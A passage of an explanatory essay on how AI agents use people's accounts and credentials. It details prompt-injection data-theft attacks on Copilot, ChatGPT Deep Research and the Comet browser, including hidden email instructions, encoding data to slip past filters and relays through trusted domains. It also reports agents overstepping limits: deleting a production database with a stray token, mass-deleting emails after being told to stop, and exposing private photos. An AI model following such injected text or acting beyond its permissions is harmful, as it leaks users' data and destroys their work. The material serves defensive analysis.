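The email waited in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. To improve the odds that Copilot would retrieve it, the researchers wrote one long message with sections on many subjects that staff ask about. Each section repeated the hidden instructions, which told Copilot to take the most sensitive information it had at hand and put it in the address of an image, which the employee's browser would then request. Microsoft had safeguards against this sort of attack, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down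 ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how each one failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for instructions to an AI. The email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an assistant, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from approved domains. One approved address, belonging to Microsoft Teams, would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.
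- Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have made the employee suspicious. The email told it not to mention the email.

Restricting images to trusted servers is still a good defence, but EchoLeak shows that it fails if a trusted server will relay requests to any other server.

The attacker could take anything in the model's input at the time: the conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as names that it had loaded in advance. This was less than everything the employee could open. If Priya had asked about the supplier, the attacker might have got the supplier's contract but not the salary spreadsheet, though the attacker could wait for another question.

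Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and Willison (2025) wrote on June 11, when the flaw became public, that the fix had been rolled out. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and firms can reportedly keep outside messages out of some of its answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a real firm.

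Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. Willison calls it an extended variant of an image trick he had already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair. The trick was old, but earlier victims generally had to point the assistant at the malicious text, whereas Copilot found it on its own.

### ShadowLeak

The other attack from 2025 didn't need the victim's browser. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering material and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail and other apps. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security firm's researchers used an email to make the feature leak personal data from an inbox.

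The attack worked only if the user had connected Gmail and left web browsing on. The attacker had to get an email into the inbox containing instructions, which could be invisible to a human reader. The user then had to ask for research on recent emails, and the inbox had to contain something worth stealing. In the demonstration, that was an employee's full name and home address in a message from the personnel department.

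At first, Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send the data to an outside address, which it recognised as malicious, and a version disguised as a request from the user. The researchers made progress once they learned which tool the agent used to open web pages and told it to use that tool, but some requests still failed and others arrived without the data. In the version that worked, they used the email to tell the agent to encode the name and address first, supposedly for security, so the software that made the web request received what looked like a harmless string of characters. Radware reports success in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran.

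The agent opened the attacker's web address from OpenAI's own servers. Nothing suspicious appeared on the user's screen, and the request never crossed the employer's network, so the employer's monitoring couldn't have caught it. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to find an approved domain that would pass the data on, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and marked it resolved on September 3. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the research isn't evidence of attacks on real victims.

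The fix didn't end this type of attack. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, January 2026) described a variant called ZombieAgent, which gave ChatGPT a web address for each letter and digit and had it spell out the stolen data by opening them one at a time. This method suggests that OpenAI had stopped the agent from adding data to an address, but not from choosing among addresses that an attacker supplied.

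### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Two further attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot became public in 2026. SearchLeak, found by the security firm Varonis, required the victim to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search instruction, which Copilot carried out with the victim's permissions. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the attack sent the data out in an image address through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way.

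SearchLeak was worse than EchoLeak in one respect, because the attacker chose what Copilot looked for and didn't have to wait for the user to ask the right question. IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick* lists emails, calendar entries, one-time login codes and confidential files among the data at risk, and says that the attacker in effect inherited the user's access. The attacker could have reached an overshared salary spreadsheet even if the victim had never heard of it. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

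The newest case is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Copilot that Cato AI Labs disclosed on December 3, 2026. The team, which has changed owners since it found EchoLeak, showed that an attack could again begin with an email and an ordinary question to Copilot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code could send data out even though Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outbound traffic.

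Microsoft fixed the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks using them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Their employer sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to be pessimistic. Still, the evidence supports their complaint, because all three routes worked in a product that Microsoft had already repaired for the same kind of attack.

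### What read-only access prevents

None of these attacks needed permission to change or send anything in the connected apps. In the EchoLeak tests, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and ShadowLeak only required the assistant to read the inbox and open a web page. A scope limits what the assistant can do in the service that issued the token, but not what the assistant's own software does with the data afterwards, such as displaying an image or visiting a website.

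Limiting the assistant to read-only access still helps. If it can read the ledger but not edit it, a hidden instruction can't use that connection to change a supplier's bank details. But if a one-time code leaks, an attacker who has Priya's password from an earlier breach could log in as her and edit the ledger directly.

Other measures can limit leaks. The provider can restrict which addresses the assistant contacts, or turn off browsing while it reads mail. The user can grant access to less data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a 2026 attack on the consumer version of Copilot. If the victim hadn't connected any apps, the attackers could take only what the victim had told Copilot. Connecting Gmail, Drive or a calendar put the contents of those apps at risk too.

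The folder scope cuts the number of Priya's files at risk from 12,000 to 40, but connecting her mail would also expose years of contracts and spreadsheets that colleagues have sent her as attachments, because a scope for reading mail covers the whole mailbox. She could instead paste the supplier's email into the chat and grant access only to the folder. An assistant following a hidden instruction in the email could then reach the 40 files and anything else in the chat or its memory, but not her mailbox.

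## Agents that work inside the user's own logins

Connecting three systems to deal with one invoice is tedious, and some services have no connector. Priya's browser already has access to everything she uses at work, so a quicker option is to let an agent click and type in it.

The agent then works in her *signed-in sessions*. Once she has logged in to a website, the site treats whoever holds her cookie as Priya until the cookie expires or she signs out. An agent that runs as a program on her laptop has similar access because the operating system normally gives a program the rights of the person who started it. Both kinds of agent act with the user's access, as a connector does, but without a scope to limit what they can do.

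### What Priya's browser opens

The agent can open all 12,000 of Priya's files to find the 40 it needs, and it can edit or delete any that she can. It can also use her mail, the ledger, and the firm's payment portal, where she is still signed in after approving a transfer this morning. Because the agent works in her browser, it needs no separate permission to use the portal. With connectors, she would have had to grant that permission, and she might have wondered why an assistant needed it to correct a ledger entry.

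Browsers normally keep websites apart, so code on a supplier's page can't read Priya's mail in the next tab. The agent can still copy text between tabs, because it moves between them as she would.

A login usually gives access to account settings as well as data. The agent could create a public link to a folder, set Priya's mail to forward to a stranger or make an API key. It could even click "accept" on an OAuth permission screen, giving another app the broad access she had avoided granting. These changes stay in place after she signs out.

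Priya's mailbox extends the agent's reach, because many websites let people reset a forgotten password by email. If she signs out of the payment portal but leaves her mail open, the agent could request a reset link, open it and choose a new password. This wouldn't work if the portal also required a code from her phone, but it would if the portal emailed the code.

The services' logs list only Priya, whereas a connector can add the app's name. This is *impersonation*, which means acting through the user's identity so that the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. If the agent makes a payment, any record that Priya didn't make it herself is in the agent provider's history. There is also no separate grant to revoke, so if she stops trusting the agent, she has to end the sessions themselves, which logs her out as well.

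Priya could limit the agent's access by giving it a separate browser profile with its own cookies. She could sign in there to her mail, the file store and the ledger, but not the payment portal. The agent could still try the password reset, and it could still open all 12,000 files.

### How a web page's text reaches the model

Browser agents typically repeat four steps:

1. The browser requests a page with Priya's cookie attached, and the site returns the page as she would see it.
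2. The agent's software sends the page's text, a screenshot or both to the model, along with her request.
3. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box.
4. The browser carries out the action, which often loads another page.

Prompt injection enters at the second step. A mail connector brings in text from people who have written to Priya, but a browser agent reads whatever is on the pages it visits, including comments and reviews by strangers. At the fourth step, an attacker can get data out by having the agent type what it has read into a form on another site. An agent in a signed-in browser therefore meets all three parts of Willison's condition for data theft from the start.

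Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity, was an early example. Chaikin and Sahib reported a flaw in it in *Agentic Browser Security*, on behalf of Brave, which makes a competing browser. Willison (2025), in a note with the same title, quotes their central finding that when a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it gave its model part of the page without separating that text from the user's instructions.

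Brave's demonstration used a Reddit comment with malicious instructions. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that when the user asked Comet to summarise the page, it fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and posted it in the comment box, where the attacker could read it. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack could take over the user's Perplexity account. One-time codes are meant to keep out people who don't control the user's mailbox, so they offer little protection against an agent that can read the mail.

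The flaw was hard to fix. According to Swipe Insight, Brave reported it on July 25, 2025, Perplexity released a fix two days later, and Brave found the fix incomplete the day after that. By August 13 the problem seemed to be gone, but further tests after Brave's announcement on August 20 showed that it remained.

Brave was building its own browser agent, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But Trail of Bits, a security firm Perplexity hired to test Comet before launch, found similar weaknesses. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from Gmail through the assistant.

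### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Developers have started to publish success rates for such attacks. Anthropic tested several Claude models in browser use with an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
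| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards did much better than Opus 4.5 with the earlier ones.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, and safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

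If the attempts had been independent, the attacker's success rate would have reached 98% after only 20. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some test cases and fail in others however often the attacker tries, so a firm may learn little about its own setup from the average.

The rates for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, are much lower. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, says resistance to prompt injection improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

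"Solved" seems too strong. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, and real attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, all 129 would fail in about one test out of twenty. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't test. The improvement over the earlier models still looks large, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

A low rate of successful attacks is less comforting when a single one exposes everything Priya can open. One alternative is to limit what the browser can do, whatever the model decides. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a system that controls a browser agent's requests to websites instead of its clicks. The agent can change a site's data only by sending a request, so a firm could in principle let it view the payment portal but block requests that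 make a payment. This would in effect restore a scope, though someone would have to work out what each request does on each site.

### Agents that run on the user's computer

Many programmers run agents on their own machines, where the agents read code, change it and run commands. Such an agent might find:

- documents, including local copies of files from the firm's file store
- configuration files, in which people often leave API keys and tokens
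- environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, and which developers often use to hold keys
- keys for logging in to other computers
- cookies from the browser, if the operating system doesn't protect them from other programs

A single command can print all the environment variables, including any keys stored in them. The output becomes part of the model's input, so the keys may end up in the provider's stored history even if nobody misuses them. Some of the keys may also give access to systems that the user has forgotten about or never meant the agent to touch.

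A sandbox on the user's own machine can remove much of this. It limits the agent to certain folders, environment variables and network addresses. If Priya copies the 40 papers on the dispute into one folder and starts the agent in a sandbox containing only that folder, the agent can read only those 40 files, as with a folder scope. To let it correct the ledger, she would have to put a credential in the sandbox. The agent could then do anything in the ledger that the credential allows, because the sandbox doesn't control what a credential permits outside the computer.

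Sandboxes and the software around them also have flaws. Rashidi, who surveyed 39 papers on the subject, checked several of these flaws against the US government's vulnerability database. One, in software that many sandboxes rely on, let a program escape into the rest of the machine. Another, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy. Developers have patched both. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, participants demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed the user to turn off the agent's permission checks.

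A list of forbidden commands is a weaker substitute for a sandbox, since an agent can usually get the same effect another way. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Another study in the survey may explain why people accept weak protection. It examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between giving agents unrestricted access to their files and facing constant requests for approval.

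An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved. Rashidi notes that in one set of measurements, agents took unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Those actions were harmless, but an unrequested action can do harm on a machine that stores many credentials.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database that these companies relied on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the deletion took the agent nine seconds and a single call to Railway, which hosted the data.

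The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that it then found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. According to an account on bubbles.town, PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete production data. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion removed them too.

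PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The AI Incident Database records that Railway also patched its safeguards.

Some details are uncertain, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. Because the agent wrote this after the event, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted that way. The data loss is better established, since Railway had to restore the data.

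Crane blames both vendors, and Railway's token seems to have been far too powerful. But PocketOS, apparently without knowing what the token allowed, had left it in a file the agent could read. A sandbox would have prevented the deletion if it had hidden that file or blocked the connection to Railway, though an agent working on staging may need that connection. A token that worked only for domains would have been more dependable protection, because no one who found it could have used it to harm the database.

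### Password brokers

A *password broker* lets an agent log in without giving it the password. On October 22, 2026, the password-manager company 1Password (2026) announced one that works with agents from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. When the agent reaches a sign-in form, it identifies itself to 1Password with a digital key. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and approves or refuses on their device. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form directly.

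The password never enters the model's input, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal it, and it doesn't end up in a chat history or saved note. This matters because an attacker who steals a password can come back months later from another computer, and may be able to use it on other sites if the victim has reused it.

But once 1Password has filled in the form, the website starts a session in the browser that the agent controls. Suppose Priya approves a login to the payment portal so that the agent can check whether the firm has already paid an invoice. If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to pay the invoice again to a different account, the agent can do so without learning her password. Aashish Tripathi of 1Password says an agent should work "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". The approval the company describes controls when the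 agent gets in, but doesn't limit what it can do in the account afterwards.

A broker gives Priya more control if the agent starts in a browser with no open sessions. The agent then has to ask the broker for access to the payment portal, so she learns of the request and can refuse it. In her everyday browser, she is already signed in, so the agent can use the portal without asking the broker.

### NIST's objections to shared logins

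NIST objects to agents using people's credentials at all, arguing in an August 2026 post that sharing them undermines accountability. It is especially concerned about financial transactions and health records, which require *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having done something. If Priya's agent pays the wrong account, the portal's log shows that Priya paid. If she denies it, nobody can tell from the log whether she is telling the truth.

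The post makes similar objections to running agents under people's local user accounts. The agent can impersonate the user and has broad access, so the firm may face consequences from actions the user neither understood nor agreed to. This setup also makes it hard for the firm to keep a central list of its agents and encourages people to store long-lived keys in local files. NIST doesn't expect local agents to disappear, and it recommends running them in a sandbox or inside a hardened "harness", the software that surrounds the model and carries out its actions.

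NIST also notes that credentials can leak when an agent asks the user for more information in the middle of a task, as some agents can, because it might ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking assistants to tools, warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. Administrators can require this inside a firm, but a shop or bank that serves the public has little control over its customers' agents and may be unable to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is working on agent credentials that would be linked to users, but NIST describes the work as early. NIST also acknowledges that people will keep sharing credentials until the secure method is the easy one, and ease was also why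 Priya chose the browser.

### When a website's owner refuses the agent

*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests whether a user's consent is enough when the website's owner objects. Amazon sued in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' password-protected accounts at the customers' request but without Amazon's permission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing, and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop and put customers' data at risk by sending private account information to its own servers.

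Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal hacking law that covers intentional access to a computer without authorization. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant did much more than that, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also suggested that Amazon was really protecting its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs".

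In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access and that it made no difference whether the customers had. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

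At the June hearing, Circuit Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depends on finding the right analogy, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

The court lifted the injunction on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Comet browser runs on the user's machine and contacts Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The judges held that this exchange doesn't by itself amount to accessing Amazon's servers. Because they regarded the assistant as a tool and not a person, they treated the user as the one accessing Amazon. A claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same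 reason.

The court held that Perplexity was probably not the party accessing Amazon, so the CFAA claim against it was likely to fail. It did not hold that a customer's consent overrides Amazon's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It leaves open other claims against Perplexity, and the court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law might make criminals of people who use agents. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks what the ruling means for those people, since Amazon might now bring claims against its customers instead.

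Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on how Comet works. The latest ruling, reported on December 1, narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

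Amazon can keep an agent out without winning in court if it can detect the agent. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage so that Muse can use them without seeing them. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the complaint about identification.

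Amazon argues that agents should work openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison fits a company that takes orders for a restaurant better than it fits a tool on the customer's own computer, which is how the Ninth Circuit saw Comet. But if the agent is only Priya's tool, its actions are hers, and she would be the one breaking the payment portal's terms if they forbid agents.

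## Personal agents that run all day, and when they must ask

An agent in Priya's browser starts when she gives it a task and stops when she closes her laptop. In the second half of 2026, Meta released Muse, OpenAI released dots and Anthropic released Claude Duet, all consumer agents that keep working after the user's laptop is closed. They can watch someone's mail and calendar, prepare work overnight and deliver the results.

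Such an agent can't ask Priya about everything it does, if only because she is asleep for part of the day. So it relies on two kinds of consent. She gives *standing permission* once, typically when she connects an app, and it covers a class of operations until someone revokes it. She gives an *approval* for a single action, just before the agent takes it.

People can easily confuse a one-time approval with standing permission, because both may amount to clicking a button. When a dot needs to sign in to a website, Priya picks a saved login and approves its use. But the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), so her approval in effect gives it standing permission to use the account.

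### What each agent may do

OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, 2026, and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. Users can set Custom Rules for which actions a dot may take on its own, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Duet, still a research preview for some US subscribers, has its own list, which Business Today describes. Reuters's launch report on Muse, published by Republic World as *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps*, mentions a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask the user first, but doesn't list which actions require this.

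| | Dots | Muse | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Its own cloud computer, with a browser | Its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in the cloud) | A virtual machine with its own browser |
| What it can connect to | Over 4,000 apps, and websites where the user approves a login | Mail, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps | More than 6,000 connectors and plugins |
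| What it may do unasked | Read-only research in connected apps, and whatever the user's rules allow | Carry on with requests in the background | Check connected accounts every few hours, flag messages, prepare replies |
| What needs approval | Using a saved login, purchases, bookings, and whatever the user adds | Cases that the monitoring agent picks out | Sending messages, making payments, signing documents, deleting files |
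| What it may not do at all | Change passwords or transfer money, which the user must do personally, and whatever the user blocks | Reuters names nothing | Trade securities or move money between accounts, even with approval |

An agent's reach depends on which of the thousands of available apps its owner has connected, possibly long ago. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a dot can use connections its owner already has in ChatGPT, and Duet likewise carries over the connected apps from an existing Claude account. An agent that works all day may still be using access that Priya granted for one invoice and has since forgotten.

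An agent that runs all day also gives an attacker more chances. The EchoLeak email had to sit in the mailbox until the employee happened to ask Copilot a suitable question. An agent that checks the mail every few hours will find a malicious message without being asked, perhaps while the user is asleep.

The Indian Express reports that a dot doing unprompted research, without an assigned task, can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control its browser or computer. This limit would block the route ShadowLeak used, provided it also covers the tool the dot uses to fetch web pages. It wouldn't necessarily stop a hidden instruction from leaving a false memory for the dot to act on later. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI saying that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", so Priya couldn't check the dot's memories for a false bank account, though she could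 check ChatGPT's saved notes for one.

The lists also have gaps. Duet must ask before it makes a payment or deletes a file, but changing a supplier's bank details in a ledger is neither. The firm would later send the money through its normal process, and whoever released the payment would see nothing odd. Anthropic's published summary doesn't cover this case, though its full rules may. A dot's owner could add a Custom Rule for it if she thought of it in advance.

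### A separate computer with Priya's accounts

TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* presents the cloud computer as a safety feature, and it does protect the user's own machine. The Cursor agent that destroyed PocketOS's database had found a token in an unrelated file. A dot can't come across tokens on Priya's laptop unless she connects the laptop to it.

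Although the dot has a separate computer, it still uses Priya's account in the firm's systems. Through a connector it can read whatever her scope covers, and with a login to the file store's website it can read all 12,000 of her files. It doesn't use the firm's own agent account, which has access to 3,000 files. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls dots "an extension of you" in one heading, which is a fair description of their access.

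Websites may still be able to tell that a dot is at work. Fingerprint's *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots* explains that a dot attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a site that checks signatures can verify that they come from OpenAI. ChatGPT Agent, an older product, uses the same signature, so the site can't tell the two apart. Because the dot signs in with its owner's accounts, checks on the account "see an ordinary customer". (Fingerprint sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making detection sound difficult.) A signed dot is better than an agent that looks exactly like Priya's browser, but only on sites that check signatures, and the payment portal may well record only her name.

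Having two computers also makes clean-up harder. If Priya signs out of the payment portal on her laptop, the dot's session there will usually continue, because the dot's browser has its own cookies. To end that session, she has to clear the site's data in the dot's browser settings. Disconnecting an app doesn't erase what the dot has already kept. Pausing the dot may not stop everything either. Tom's Guide warns that users may have to stop scheduled tasks, and work the dot has handed to other OpenAI products, one by one.

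OpenAI's December 2 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises that each dot will soon have its own email address. People could then copy the dot into a discussion about a meeting time, for example. The address would give the dot its own name in correspondence but wouldn't change whose files it opens. (Companies can already give specialist dots their own credentials.) It would also give strangers another way to send text to the agent, unless OpenAI restricts who can write to it.

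### An instruction, a reviewer or a fixed rule

Suppose Priya wants her agent never to delete mail without asking. She can write that in its instructions, a second model can review its actions beforehand, or the software around the model can block deletions until she clicks to approve them. These may look much the same to her, but they fail in different ways.

Tom's Guide recommends several instructions for a new dot, including never to send a message until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients. This is sensible advice, and Tom's Guide adds that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict its access. The model usually follows such an instruction but doesn't have to.

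*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) gives two reasons why instructions fail in long tasks. The user may later say something that seems to contradict them. The conversation may also grow too long for the model's input, so the software condenses the older parts and can lose an instruction given at the start.

Lambert's example comes from OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Meta modeled Muse. In February 2026, the OpenClaw agent of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, started deleting her emails in bulk even though she explicitly told it to stop. According to a news headline he links to, it deleted 200 emails. An order to stop, typed into the conversation, is one more piece of text that the model may or may not follow, and an instruction to ask first would have had the same weakness. Lambert writes that "the control and the actor live in the same location".

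A second model partly separates them. Muse's monitoring agent works this way, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act", which could be a model, a set of rules or both. A reviewer that starts afresh with each action can't lose its instructions over hours of conversation. It can also make judgements that are hard to write down as rules, for instance that two deletions look like tidying but two hundred look like a mistake.

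It might have stopped Yue's agent. But the reviewer is also a model, so it can misjudge an action or be misled by malicious text inside it. If a user has asked for a thorough clean-up, the reviewer may conclude that she wanted mass deletion.

An incident in Meta's internal tests of Muse suggests how a reviewer can fall short. According to posts that Reuters saw, someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Reuters doesn't say who could see them, or whether the monitoring agent had reviewed and approved the step, and Meta didn't comment. One incident can't show how often this happens, but the request was harmless and no attacker was involved. Giving the agent access to one album instead of the whole photo library would have limited the exposure, whatever the agent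 or its monitor decided.

The strongest limit is a rule in software that the agent can't change. The model can only propose an action, such as deleting message 4,117. Before anything happens, the harness, the software around the model, looks up "delete" in a table. If the entry is "ask", the harness shows the user the proposed action and deletes the message only after she clicks to approve it. Even a model that is confused, overeager or under an attacker's influence can't delete the message without her approval. Lambert built his own assistant so that the harness enforces the rules.

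Such a rule would have stopped Yue's agent at the first email. A stop button that makes the harness refuse all further actions would also have worked, because the harness would refuse them regardless of what the model output.

A fixed rule has its own weaknesses:

- It covers only the operations its author thought of. An agent that may not delete mail might be able to create a filter that deletes it, or move everything to a folder that empties itself.
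- It can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one. It can only hold every payment and ask.
- The agent must not be able to edit it. If the table is a file on a laptop where the agent can change files, the rule is really just another instruction.
- It works better with connectors than in a browser. A connector has a named operation for sending a message, and the harness can block that name. On a website the agent only clicks and types, so some other program has to recognise that this particular click transfers money.

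OpenAI requires users to change passwords and transfer money themselves. On an unfamiliar site, this presumably depends on the dot recognising that it's about to do one of these things, so the requirement may be less firm than it sounds. OpenAI also says that users approve every purchase. Tom's Guide adds that purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, require biometric verification, such as a fingerprint, which a model can't supply. But a dot can also pay with a card that the user has saved on a shop's website, and there the approval seems to depend more on the dot recognising that it's about to buy something.

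### When people stop reading the requests

Requiring approval for every action would make an agent very safe if people read the requests, but NIST doubts that they will. It compares the problem to an attack on services that send a prompt to the user's phone when someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger prompts repeatedly until the victim accepts one to make them stop. NIST argues that an agent that asks too often similarly trains its user to click "allow" reflexively so that the work can continue.

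The agent's requests are in one respect harder to handle than login prompts. Someone who gets a login prompt when they aren't logging in can refuse it without thinking. Priya can't rely on such a rule, because she did start the task and nearly all of the agent's requests are legitimate.

An agent that asked before every action would make 43 requests to handle the disputed invoice: one to read the supplier's email, 40 to open the files, one to send the reply and one to correct the ledger. Only the last two actions can do lasting harm. If Priya reads the first five requests carefully and then starts clicking through, she'll approve those two without reading them.

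Working overnight makes this worse. The agent can't get an answer at 2 a.m., so its requests pile up, and she finds them all in the morning, when she has other things to do.

NIST gives no figures for how often people approve without reading, and MiniScope couldn't measure this because its users were simulated. NIST also considers blame, since a firm may want approvals partly to show later that a person agreed. If Priya clicked without reading, the record shows consent she never really gave, so it isn't good evidence of who decided what.

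The usual reply is that people should get fewer requests, in better places. A rough way to decide where is to ask only when

p · L · r > c

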